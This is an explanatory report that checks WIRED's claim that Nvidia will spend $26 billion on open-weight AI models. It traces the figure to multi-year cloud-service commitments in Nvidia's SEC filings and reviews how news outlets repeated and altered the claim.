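# Nvidia's reported $26 billion plan for open AI models

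## Background: Nvidia's filings and its open models

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips developers use to train and run most large AI models. On 11 March 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that the company would spend $26 billion over five years building open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same sum appears in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report of 19 November 2025, as the total the company had contracted to pay for rented cloud computing. A budget of that size for open models would put Nvidia among the largest backers of AI that others may use for free, but spending on rented computing could cover open models along with much else. Whether the $26 billion is a budget for open models depends partly on accounting and partly on how companies build AI models.

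### Nvidia's business

Nvidia began in California in 1993 with graphics chips for personal computers. Its main product, the graphics processor or GPU, carries out many simple calculations at the same time, which suits both video games and neural networks. In the *Business* section of its annual report, Nvidia traces its move into AI to CUDA, the software it introduced in 2006 so that programmers could use GPUs for calculations other than graphics, and to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that ran on its GPUs and won a well-known competition in 2012.

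Most of Nvidia's revenue now comes from data centres, the buildings full of networked computers where AI models run. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, 65% more than the year before, and net income of $120.1 billion. Data centres supplied $193.7 billion of that revenue, or about 90%, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* (2026). Gaming brought in $16.0 billion, and the rest came from workstation graphics, cars and sales to other manufacturers. Revenue has kept growing since then. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) lists $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, including $89.0 billion from data centres.

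Nvidia has no revenue category for AI models. It sells software licences as part of its data centre business, but its open models are free to download. The reported $26 billion is equal to a little over six weeks of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, but it exceeds the company's entire research and development expense for that year, which was $18.5 billion.

In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, slightly over half of Nvidia's data centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Several of them are also cloud providers, which rent out computing in their data centres, often on chips they have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia also rents computing from cloud providers, so they are both its customers and its suppliers.

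### Quarterly and annual reports

A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It must file a Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year and a Form 10-K for the full year. It uses Form 8-K to report particular events between those filings. The SEC publishes 10-Ks and 10-Qs on its EDGAR website and must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years.

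A 10-K generally includes an auditor's opinion, while a 10-Q is shorter, less detailed and unaudited, according to *How to read a 10-K* (2020), a guide for business journalists. PricewaterhouseCoopers, Nvidia's auditor since 2004, signed its opinion on the fiscal 2026 accounts on 25 February 2026, the day Nvidia filed its *10-K* (2026). The $26 billion figure comes from a 10-Q, so no auditor had given an opinion on it when it appeared, which is normal and no reason to doubt it. In both forms, the relevant details are in the notes to the financial statements.

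Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so it fell almost entirely in calendar 2025. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52 and ends on 31 January 2027.

Nvidia's fiscal-year numbering makes its filings easy to confuse. "A 2025 filing" could mean the quarterly report of November 2025, which covers the third quarter of fiscal 2026, or the annual report for fiscal 2025, which came out in February 2025 and mostly describes events of 2024. Nvidia files its 10-K in late February and its next 10-Q in late May, so neither was due in the weeks around the WIRED article.

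### Commitments, expenses and plans

A commitment is money that a company has contracted to pay in future. The company discloses it in the notes to its accounts, and normally records it as an expense only as it receives what it ordered. Suppose, for example, that a small company signs a three-year contract to rent computing from a cloud provider for $10 million a year, paid at the end of each year.

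| Date | Expense for the year | Commitment still to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Day of signing | none yet | $30 million |
| End of year 1 | $10 million | $20 million |
| End of year 2 | $10 million | $10 million |
| End of year 3 | $10 million | nothing |

On the day it signs, the company has a commitment of $30 million and has spent nothing. Each year, $10 million of that commitment becomes an expense, so adding the original commitment to the three years of expenses would count the same money twice.

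If the company signs another contract, worth $25 million, at the end of the second year, its commitment rises from $10 million to $35 million. Someone who saw only the $35 million might take it for a new spending programme, although $10 million of it is left over from the old contract. The total also doesn't show what the computers are for, since it would be the same whether the company trained a model on them, designed a product with them or rented them out to its own customers.

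If the company had bought machines for $30 million instead of renting them, the purchase would count as capital spending. The company would pay the cash up front, record the machines as an asset on its balance sheet, and record the expense over several years as the machines lost value.

A stated plan is less binding than a commitment. When managers tell shareholders that they expect to spend more on computing next year, they can still change their minds, and no supplier can demand the money. A budget for open models would be the same kind of plan, with a specific amount and purpose. A company may well have such a budget without publishing it.

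Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026 contain examples of all of these. The $18.5 billion for research and development is an expense, which the income statement does not break down by project. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026), the chapter of the 10-K where managers explain the year's results, puts capital spending at $6.1 billion. It also includes a stated plan, since Nvidia said it expected to spend more in fiscal 2027, but gives no amount. The same chapter describes an investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that Nvidia was still finalizing, and warns that the deal might never be completed.

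The largest commitment in those accounts is for manufacturing, components and capacity rather than cloud computing. On 25 January 2026 Nvidia had committed $95.2 billion to its suppliers for these, substantially all of it payable by the end of fiscal 2027. That was nearly twice the company's total liabilities of $49.5 billion. Because the suppliers have not yet delivered, the money is not yet a debt, and the balance sheet shows only a dash beside "Commitments and contingencies", with a reference to the note that gives the figures.

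A commitment is firmer than a plan, but the terms vary by contract. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of its supply agreements before it places firm orders, sometimes at a cost. A commitment can also become an expense that brings the company nothing useful. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, one of its AI chips, to China. Demand for the chip fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for purchases it had already agreed to make.

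### Open-weight models, parameters and pretraining

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside that function. A modern model has billions of them, and they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the parameters, the right software and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

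The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download. The parameters of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send text and receive text back, usually for a fee. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that fee. Users pay for their own computing, but they can alter the model and keep using it even if the developer loses interest.

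Many people call open-weight models "open source", but strictly that term requires more than published parameters. If a developer withholds the training data and code, others can use the model but cannot rebuild it. The press often uses the two terms interchangeably. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, a news article on the WIRED report, uses both in its first few sentences to describe the same $26 billion plan. Nvidia publishes more than the parameters for many of its models, including training data and software, but "open-weight" is the safer term for the whole family.

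Developers set the parameters by training, and the longest stage is usually pretraining. They split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run it through the model. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of GPUs, for weeks or months. In shorter stages afterward, developers train the model to follow instructions, solve problems or use other software.

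The cost of pretraining depends mainly on the number of tokens and on how many parameters are used to process each one. Older designs use all of them. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which a small router picks a few of the network's many separate blocks for each token, and only the parameters used for that token are "active". Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia released in December 2025, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It therefore needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of an older-style model of the same size, so a model's total size can be a poor guide to the cost of making it. The computer must still hold all 30 billion parameters in memory.

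Open-weight models are useful to other developers because the expensive pretraining is already done. A developer can download the finished parameters and train the model a little further for a small fraction of the original cost. Nvidia has done this, and has also pretrained its own models.

### Nemotron before March 2026

Nvidia released the first models in its Nemotron family, called Nemotron-3 8B, in November 2023. They had 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia intended them for companies that wanted to build their own chatbots. Despite the name, they belong to a different generation from the Nemotron 3 models of two years later. Nemotron-4 340B followed in June 2024. It had 340 billion parameters, all of them active, and Nvidia offered it mainly for producing synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training other models.

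For about a year after that, Nvidia largely built on models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had pretrained. In October 2024 Nvidia released a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 that it had trained further. In March and April 2025 it released the Llama Nemotron models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Nvidia's engineers made the largest, which had 253 billion parameters, by cutting down a Llama model with 405 billion. In August 2025 the company released Nemotron Nano 2, a small model that it had pretrained itself, along with much of the training data.

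Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, in three sizes. A news article, *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, gives the sizes as 30 billion parameters for Nano, roughly 100 billion for Super and around 500 billion for Ultra. Only Nano was available immediately. Nvidia promised the other two for the first half of 2026, and Super came out at the time of the WIRED report. In its annual results, published in February, Nvidia (2026) included the Nemotron 3 debut in a long list of the quarter's highlights, along with chips, partnerships and investments.

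In its annual report, Nvidia calls itself "the leader in accelerating and releasing open AI models". This may be true by number of releases, since the company also publishes models for robots, self-driving cars and weather forecasting. It was not true of the most capable open-weight language models, which in early 2026 came mostly from China, where the main developers were DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them, about ten times as many as Nemotron 3 Nano activates.

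The Decoder wrote of the "growing dominance" of Chinese models, and its headline said Nvidia was filling a gap left by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. That description fits Meta best, because its Llama models had led the field until Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. OpenAI had published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first open language models since 2019, and Anthropic had never released the parameters of a Claude model. Still, there were few strong American open models, and at the start of March 2026 Nvidia's newest was a 30-billion-parameter model, with two larger ones on the way.

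## What was reported, and what the filings say

On 11 March 2026, WIRED published an article headlined "Nvidia Will Spend $26 Billion to Build Open-Weight AI Models, Filings Show". WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend the money over the next five years, attributed the figure to "a 2025 financial filing", and said Nvidia executives had confirmed the news in interviews. It did not identify which line of the filing contains the figure, and few of the outlets that repeated the claim seem to have searched Nvidia's filings to check it.

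### What the executives confirmed

Other outlets quoted two of those executives. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, told WIRED that "Nvidia is taking open model development much more seriously". *Nvidia Confirms Building AI Models That Compete With Its Own Biggest Customers* (Malik, 2026) repeats the remark. The Decoder quotes Catanzaro on Nvidia's interest in a diverse AI industry, and Kari Briski, vice president of generative AI software, on using the models to test the company's own data centre equipment. Neither mentions $26 billion or any other sum in these remarks, so the quotes don't confirm the reported figure.

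The confirmation of the amount therefore rests on WIRED's own sentence about the interviews, which leaves unclear what the executives were asked. A reporter might write that they confirmed the story whether they agreed that Nvidia was spending $26 billion on open models over five years or only that it was putting serious money into them. The second answer would confirm much less, because it would not establish the budget.

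The retellings differ on what the executives confirmed. The Decoder reported that they "confirmed the plans". Malik wrote that they were "confirming progress previously hinted at in a 2025 regulatory filing", which is a much weaker claim and may not cover the money at all. Yet Malik begins the same article by saying that Nvidia has "earmarked" $26 billion for its own models, which means the company has set the money aside for that purpose.

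### How the claim changed as others repeated it

Some outlets stayed close to WIRED's report. Keegan, in *$26B*, credited WIRED and kept the reference to a 2025 financial filing, but wrote that Nvidia would spend the money to "train" models, where WIRED had "build". Training mostly takes computing, while building a model also takes staff and data. The change brings the claim closer to what Nvidia's filing contains, probably by accident. LLMBase's *Nvidia Plans $26 Billion Investment in Open-Weight AI Models Through 2030* (2026) gave 2030 as the end date, counting 2026 as the first of the five years.

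Coverage was less accurate about the date of the filing. The Decoder began its article with "An SEC filing reveals", without giving the year, so a reader in March 2026 would naturally have assumed that the filing was new. *NVIDIA Invests $26 Billion in Open-Weight AI Models* dates the SEC filings to March 2026, but WIRED's article, where the story originated, cites a filing from 2025 and doesn't support the March date. The error most likely arose because the year was left out and the date of the news was taken for the date of the filing. The undated phrase "Filings Show" in WIRED's headline would have made that mistake easy.

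Liang's *How Nvidia is leveraging DeepSeek R1 surge to cement hardware–model domination* says Nvidia itself announced a five-year, $26 billion investment on 11 March, and does not mention a filing. It reports the investment alongside Nemotron 3 Super, a model Nvidia did release that day. An announcement would be a public promise to invest, whereas WIRED had described a figure in an old filing that executives confirmed when a reporter brought it up.

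The period also changed in Malik's article on the investor site Stocktwits. One of the opening summary points gives the spending as $26 billion "over the next four years", but the first sentence of the main text gives five years and credits WIRED. The page carries no correction. The simplest explanation is a mistake in the summary. Someone may conceivably have counted the four complete fiscal years with a definite end in Nvidia's payment schedule, but the amounts for those years do not add up to $26 billion.

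Other accounts contain details that don't fit a five-year plan. PWS's *Nvidia Bets $26 Billion on Open-Source AI Revolution* repeats WIRED's five years, but also reports that Nvidia expects to spend the money within 18 to 24 months and to launch its first self-developed models in late 2026 or early 2027. These details apparently come from Futunn News, a financial news service that PWS cites just before giving them. The launch dates also appear in *Nvidia's $26B bet on open-source AI models signals a dramatic shift* (2026), dated 11 March, so they were circulating the day WIRED's article appeared. The launch dates cannot be right, because Nvidia had already released models it had pretrained itself, including Nemotron Nano 2 in August 2025.

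ScatterAI's *Nvidia Is Spending $26 Billion to Own the Model Layer* (2026) differs most from WIRED's original story. It lists WIRED among its sources, but describes Nvidia as acquiring stakes in the model business and argues that the company's investments favour closed models, which is nearly the opposite of what WIRED reported. Nvidia also buys shares in companies that make AI models, and ScatterAI may have confused those purchases with the reported spending on open models.

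### The commitments note of November 2025

Nvidia filed its 10-Q for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 on 19 November 2025, sixteen weeks before WIRED's article. In Note 11, "Commitments and Contingencies", Nvidia disclosed $26 billion of "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments" as of 26 October 2025, the last day of the quarter. The note also sets out the payments, which are spread over several future years.

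| Fiscal year | Approximate calendar period | Payments due | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (fourth quarter only) | November 2025 to January 2026 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2027 | February 2026 to January 2027 | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $6 billion | $13 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| 2030 | February 2029 to January 2030 | $4 billion | $22 billion |
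| 2031 and later | from February 2030 | $4 billion | $26 billion |

In the rest of the paragraph, Nvidia warns that the cloud providers may reduce or terminate some of the capacity or sell it to others, in which case Nvidia would owe less. The $26 billion is therefore the most that Nvidia had to pay under the agreements it had signed by that date. Nvidia expects the agreements to support its "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's cloud computing service, which runs on capacity that the company rents from cloud providers. The paragraph does not mention open models, Nemotron or any other project by name, and it does not divide the money between research and DGX Cloud.

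The cloud commitments are the second largest of four groups of commitments in the note. The largest is $50.3 billion for manufacturing, supply and capacity, almost all of it due by the end of fiscal 2027. Nvidia had also committed $6.5 billion to investments, including $5 billion for Intel shares, and $2.1 billion to unspecified other purposes, again mostly payable by the end of fiscal 2027. Only the cloud commitments have a schedule extending past 2030.

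Other figures in the same accounts also round to $26 billion. Nvidia had $26.1 billion in current liabilities, the debts it expected to settle within a year, and it had bought back $26.2 billion of its own shares in the first nine months of the previous fiscal year. Neither could be the source of a five-year spending plan, because the liabilities were short-term and the buyback money was already spent.

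If WIRED took its $26 billion figure from Nvidia's cloud commitments, it must have used the November 10-Q. Nvidia published one 10-K and three 10-Qs in calendar 2025, but the commitments were far below $26 billion in the spring and summer. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* puts them at $12.6 billion three months before the November figure. By the figures in 张's *万亿参数！英伟达被曝正在开发新一代AI，目标直指全球顶尖开源模型*, a Chinese article on Nvidia's next generation of models, the April 2025 total was around a third of the $28 billion committed by April 2026.

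The $26 billion amount had been public since November. While fiscal 2026 was still under way, the trade publication Techstrong IT reported that Nvidia had doubled its commitment to rent cloud computing, and gave the $26 billion total and most of the yearly payments. It described the purpose as securing GPUs for Nvidia's "own internal projects". Keegan wrote that WIRED was the first to report the information, which was true of the link to open models but not of the amount.

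### Four, five or six years

If the $26 billion figure comes from the cloud commitments, the payment schedule provides a check on the periods that different outlets reported.

The payments do not reach $26 billion within four years. Those for fiscal 2027 to 2030 are $6 billion, $6 billion, $5 billion and $4 billion, for a total of $21 billion. Adding the last quarter of fiscal 2026 brings the sum to $22 billion over four and a quarter years, still $4 billion short. The remaining $4 billion falls after fiscal 2030. Nvidia appears to round each payment to the nearest billion, but rounding cannot close the gap, because that last amount would be at least $3.5 billion before rounding.

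The reported five years roughly matches the payment schedule. Payments for fiscal 2027 to 2031 and later total $25 billion, and the last quarter of fiscal 2026 accounts for the other $1 billion. If all of the last row falls in fiscal 2031, the $26 billion covers five and a quarter years, from late October 2025 to late January 2031, which a journalist would reasonably shorten to five. Nvidia's fiscal years run almost a year ahead of the calendar, so fiscal 2027 to 2031 is nearly the same period as calendar 2026 to 2030, and LLMBase's "through 2030" also fits the schedule.

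Nvidia lists the final $4 billion as due in fiscal 2031 "and later" but does not disclose how much is due after that year, so the agreements could run well beyond five years. WIRED's "over the next five years" is also slightly off if counted from the article's date. The last quarter of fiscal 2026 had ended by 11 March 2026, so the $1 billion due in it was no longer a future payment.

Techstrong IT gave the period as six years, as did the trade publication DataCenterDynamics in a headline. They were counting the fiscal years the payments fall in, although Nvidia had only a quarter of the first one left. Five and six years describe the same schedule, so the difference between WIRED and the earlier coverage is not evidence that they had different figures.

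The 18 to 24 months in PWS's account do not match the payment schedule for Nvidia's cloud commitments. Payments for fiscal 2027 and 2028, about two years, come to $12 billion, less than half of the $26 billion total. Nvidia could spend on open models faster than it pays its cloud bills, but then the $26 billion figure would have to come from somewhere other than the cloud commitments. PWS, like WIRED, attributes the figure to a 2025 filing.

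### The annual report, and March 2026

Nvidia had already updated the figure by the time WIRED's article appeared. In its finance chief's commentary on the fiscal 2026 results, Nvidia reported $27.0 billion in multi-year cloud service agreements as of 25 January 2026, up from $26.0 billion a quarter earlier. It filed its 10-K for the year on 25 February (*Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2026). *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026) also gives the 10-K's total as about $27 billion, with agreements that extend into fiscal 2032 and beyond.

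The total rose from $26 billion in November to $27 billion in February, although Nvidia was due to pay $1 billion of it in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. Without changes to the agreements, the total would have fallen to $25 billion, so Nvidia must have added about $2 billion in new or extended agreements, after subtracting any capacity that the cloud providers took back. The last, open-ended group of payments began in fiscal 2031 in the November schedule and in fiscal 2032 in the February one. The total has since risen to $29 billion, as of the August 2026 results, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

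The finance chief's commentary gives the purpose as "the growing needs of our research and development efforts", whereas the November 10-Q named both research and development and DGX Cloud. The commentary is a summary, and Nvidia may have shortened the description, so the missing reference to DGX Cloud is weak evidence that the company had changed its plans for the computers.

WIRED's $26 billion matches the cloud total in Nvidia's older filing. The total is $27 billion in the 10-K, which was Nvidia's latest filing in March 2026. WIRED also described its source as a filing from 2025, which fits the older filing. The 10-K could be called a 2025 filing too, because it covers a fiscal year that fell mostly in 2025, but its amount doesn't match WIRED's.

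Nvidia published no quarterly or annual report in March 2026. Its next 10-Q covers the quarter that ended on 26 April. 鲍's *英伟达开源战略升级* cites that filing for its figures on Nvidia's largest customers. Nvidia could in principle disclose a large new programme in an 8-K, but an 8-K from March 2026 could not be the "2025 financial filing" that WIRED relied on.

### Whether the filings contain a budget for open models

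The November 10-Q contains no statement that Nvidia will spend $26 billion on open-weight models, as the blog post *Nvidia Open-Weight Models* pointed out soon after WIRED's report, and no such budget under another name. Nvidia spent $13.0 billion on research and development in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, including $4.7 billion in the third quarter. About $3.5 billion of the nine-month total was pay in shares. Neither the 10-Q nor the annual accounts break down research and development spending by project. The total includes the cost of Nemotron along with the cost of designing chips, networking equipment and software.

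Under investment commitments in Note 11, Nvidia disclosed that it had signed a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest in OpenAI and, in November 2025, an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These deals would give Nvidia stakes in other companies that earn their money mainly from closed models. The $2.1 billion of "other commitments" could conceivably include something for open models, but it is less than a tenth of the $26 billion that WIRED reported.

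The 10-K likewise gives no amount for Nvidia's own open models. Its overview of the year lists $17.5 billion of investments in private companies and infrastructure funds, some of it in AI model makers that buy Nvidia's products, and $3.5 billion of guarantees for young companies that need land, power and buildings for data centres. The overview mentions open-source AI as a development that could reduce demand for Nvidia's products if people run the models on competitors' chips. Nvidia attributes the growth of its operating expenses to pay and "compute and infrastructure costs", without breaking the growth down by project.

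Nvidia may still have an unpublished budget for open models, and $26 billion would not be implausible. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $5.2 billion a year, or 28% of the $18.5 billion Nvidia spent on research and development in fiscal 2026. That would be a large share for products that Nvidia gives away, but the company could afford it, and the share would shrink as the research budget grew.

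### How strong the match is

WIRED's figure matches the cloud commitments in amount and filing year, and also in period if the open-ended last row counts as one year. For this to be a coincidence, Nvidia would have to have disclosed a second $26 billion figure in a 2025 filing, also covering about five years, for open models. Such a disclosure would have been unusual, and investors and journalists who follow Nvidia's accounts closely would probably have noticed it long before March.

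WIRED's wording also suggests that the figure came from the cloud line. The headline's "will spend" fits a contractual commitment better than a budget that managers can still change. The two accounts that trace the figure to a particular passage also identify the cloud line. *Nvidia Open-Weight Models* quotes it and calls WIRED's version "journalism synthesis, not literal accounting language", and *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* presents the whole story as one about cloud agreements. Neither cites anyone at WIRED or Nvidia on where the number came from, so they show little more than that other readers made the same comparison.

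The main weakness in the case is that WIRED does not say which line of the filing it used. It also had interviews with the people who run Nvidia's work on open models, which readers of the 10-Q did not. Those executives may have confirmed a plan that is wider than the cloud agreements, or one that only partly overlaps with them. They may also have said that most of the rented computing was for open models, which would make the article more accurate than the filing alone suggests. Without a transcript of the interviews, or a statement from Nvidia that connects the two figures, the match remains an inference. It is a strong one, and no document supports the alternative of a separate $26 billion budget.

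If the inference is right, $26 billion is a poor measure of what Nvidia will spend on open models. It is too high to the extent that Nvidia uses the rented computers for other research or for DGX Cloud customers. But it leaves out any cloud agreements signed after October 2025 and everything that Nvidia does not rent from a cloud provider, including its own machines and its researchers' salaries. Those salaries are substantial, since 张 reports that the paper on one recent major Nvidia model had as many as 570 authors.

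There is good evidence that at least some of the rented computing goes to open models. On 16 March 2026, five days after WIRED's article, Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI developers that would work with it on an open model to be trained on DGX Cloud. Nvidia had named DGX Cloud in the 10-Q as one of two uses for the rented computing. The announcement does not show how much of DGX Cloud the model would need.

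Later coverage ties the cloud commitments more closely to the models. In August 2026 the technology news site The Information published an article on Nemotron 4, the next generation of Nvidia's models, based on interviews with people who work on the project. 张's summary of the article treats the commitments as a sign of how much computing Nvidia is putting into the models. It compares a year's payments, about $7 billion, with the far larger spending of OpenAI and Anthropic and with the total that most leading open-model developers have ever raised. That comparison is fair only if most of the rented computing goes to Nemotron, and the summary gives no figure for the share. 박 also links the $27 billion in the annual report to Nemotron 4, but more cautiously, saying that Nvidia uses the rented servers for AI research and development.

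By August, at least two other news outlets had named the cloud commitments and connected them to Nvidia's open models. WIRED seems to have made the same connection in March without naming the commitments. *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that when Reuters asked about The Information's article, Nvidia pointed to its earlier remarks about working on Nemotron 4 but did not confirm the details. Briski emailed a statement about why Nvidia is investing in Nemotron, but the passage Reuters quoted, like the March remarks, gives no amount.

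## What the cloud contracts pay for

Under its cloud agreements, Nvidia rents its own chips back from the cloud providers that bought them, as 박 explains. The contracts pay for research, but they also bring money to Nvidia's customers, and outsiders can't easily separate the two purposes.

### From chip sale to research expense

A cloud provider first buys servers with Nvidia GPUs, either from Nvidia or from a manufacturer that assembles them, and installs them in a data centre. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the chips. Nvidia also agrees to rent some of the provider's capacity for several years, and adds the total rent to its cloud commitment. Once the machines are running, Nvidia records the rent as an expense each month and the commitment shrinks. Rent for Nvidia's own researchers counts as research and development expense. If Nvidia resells the capacity to outside customers,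 the rent would normally count as a cost of revenue.

In a hypothetical deal, a provider buys $100 million of Nvidia servers, and Nvidia agrees to rent half of them for four years at $18 million a year. On delivery, Nvidia would record up to $100 million of revenue and a $72 million commitment, but no rent expense. It would record the $72 million as an expense over the next four years. The rent would have to cover the building, electricity, staff and the provider's profit as well as the chips.

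Nvidia can also agree to rent GPUs from a cloud company before the company buys them. Neoclouds, which Nvidia calls "AI clouds", are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. They usually have to borrow to buy the GPUs, and lenders prefer a borrower with several years of promised rent from Nvidia to one that still has to find customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026), which summarises that article, explains that Nvidia's promises to buy capacity make it easier to finance the data centres and the Nvidia chips inside them.

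Nvidia could instead keep more of the chips it makes for the data centres it runs itself. But it would need buildings and electricity for them, which a cloud provider has already secured, and Nvidia warns in its annual report that both could run short. The commitments notes in Nvidia's filings don't name the providers or give a price per GPU, so they don't show how the rent is split between giants such as Microsoft and neoclouds that depend on Nvidia's support.

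### Who uses the rented computers

In November 2025 Nvidia said the capacity was for research and development and for DGX Cloud. In its 10-Q of 26 August 2026, Nvidia (2026) is much more specific, describing the cloud agreements as infrastructure for developing its autonomous vehicle software and "our open models, such as NVIDIA Nemotron, Cosmos, and GR00T". Cosmos models generate and predict video of physical scenes, which developers use to train robots and cars. GR00T models control humanoid robots.

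This is the best available evidence that WIRED was broadly right about the purpose of the money. Nvidia now connects the cloud line to open models, which it had not done in the filing that contained the $26 billion figure. But it wrote the new description nine months later, after adding contracts and paying off part of the old ones. It also doesn't say how much is for open models and how much is for driving software. Companies train driving software on enormous amounts of video, so its share could be large. Even if that share were very small, the money would not be for Nemotron alone, because the open models also include Cosmos and GR00T.

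Nvidia also develops models for biology, called BioNeMo. The August description does not list them, but it introduces its examples with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. Nvidia's chip designers seem to rely mainly on other computers, because Nvidia describes a separate group of data centre leases as primarily for "engineering, product design, and testing" of its chips, networking products and systems. This may have been different in 2025, since the older phrase, "research and development efforts", could include chip design. Some of the original $26 billion may therefore have been for chip design.

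Nvidia has not published DGX Cloud's share of the capacity. In the 10-Q for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia wrote that it would use the agreements "primarily" for research and development, and no longer mentioned DGX Cloud. It had also removed DGX Cloud from the description of its business segments. That change means little by itself, since Nvidia shortened the whole description and also removed its Jetson robot computers.

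In the same filing, Nvidia said it expected $2.6 billion of future revenue from contracts longer than a year for cloud services, hardware support, software support and licences. Even if all of that came from DGX Cloud customers, it would be less than a tenth of the $30 billion that Nvidia had committed to cloud providers at that date. The figure excludes shorter contracts, so DGX Cloud revenue could be higher, but the comparison still suggests that Nvidia rents most of the computers for its own use.

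Nvidia also uses DGX Cloud for its own projects, such as the Nemotron Coalition's model, so some of the capacity it labelled "DGX Cloud" in 2025 may have gone to open models.

### Research costs outside the cloud contracts

Nvidia's research and development expense rose 43% in fiscal 2026, from $12.9 billion to $18.5 billion. Nvidia attributes the increase to a 29% rise in pay and benefits and a 79% rise in compute and infrastructure costs. It does not give either cost in dollars, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate. If these were the only research costs, computing would have risen from about $3.7 billion to $6.6 billion and pay from about $9.2 billion to $11.9 billion. Nvidia has other research costs, such as materials for developing new products, so the computing figure could be wrong by a billion dollars or two.

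By that estimate, about a third of research spending in fiscal 2026 went to computing, on both Nvidia's own machines and rented ones. Staff pay was a larger expense, and the cloud line excludes it.

The $26 billion is 1.4 times that year's research expense, but the contracts run for more than five years, so it is fairer to compare the two over the same months. In April 2026, Nvidia expected to pay cloud providers $6 billion over the last three quarters of fiscal 2027. Its research expense was $7.1 billion in the July quarter, which would come to about $21 billion over three quarters at that rate. If all the cloud rent were for research, it would be about 28% of research spending. Research spending in the first half of fiscal 2027 was 62% higher than a year earlier.

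The cloud line also excludes Nvidia's data centre leases. A cloud provider supplies working computers, whereas a data centre lease provides a building with power and cooling, in which the tenant usually installs its own machines. Once a lease begins, it also appears on the balance sheet as a liability, but a cloud agreement normally does not.

These leases have grown much faster than the cloud agreements. By October 2025 Nvidia had signed $7.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. By April 2026 the figure was $32.4 billion, more than the cloud commitment. In July 2026 Nvidia reported $25 billion of such leases for its own use, with terms of up to twenty years, and another $20 billion that it expected to reassign to other companies. Of the $25 billion, $20 billion is due in fiscal 2032 or later. If the trend continues, the cloud commitment will become a less complete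 measure of Nvidia's research computing.

Investments in other companies are separate too. As of July 2026, Nvidia had promised to put $25 billion into AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Nvidia gets shares for that money, and any computing the companies buy with it belongs to them.

### How providers can take capacity back

The providers can sell capacity to other customers, which lowers Nvidia's commitment. This freedom is most valuable to them when GPUs are scarce. For the provider, such a contract works like a guaranteed minimum price. If Nvidia has agreed to pay $10 million a year for a group of servers, the provider earns more by accepting another customer's offer of $13 million, but it will prefer to keep Nvidia if the best outside offer is $7 million.

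Nvidia explained this kind of contract in more detail in August 2026, when it disclosed a second group of commitments to rent computing capacity, worth $36 billion, called "AI cloud agreements". An AI cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent capacity from it. The company can stop providing that capacity at any time and sell it to someone else at a better rate. Nvidia's commitment falls as outside customers use the machines, or as Nvidia uses them for its own research. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue from outside customers.

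The $36 billion is separate from the $29 billion cloud line that Nvidia reported on the same date. The $36 billion category did not appear in Nvidia's April filing. Nvidia may have moved some older contracts into it, but the cloud line fell by only $1 billion from April's $30 billion, so most of the $36 billion was probably new. Payments under the $36 billion in agreements don't begin until fiscal 2028.

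Providers may have less freedom to resell than the filing suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a report that Nvidia had told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied pausing the programme. If the report about approval is right, Nvidia has some influence over which customers can take on capacity and so reduce the rent it owes.

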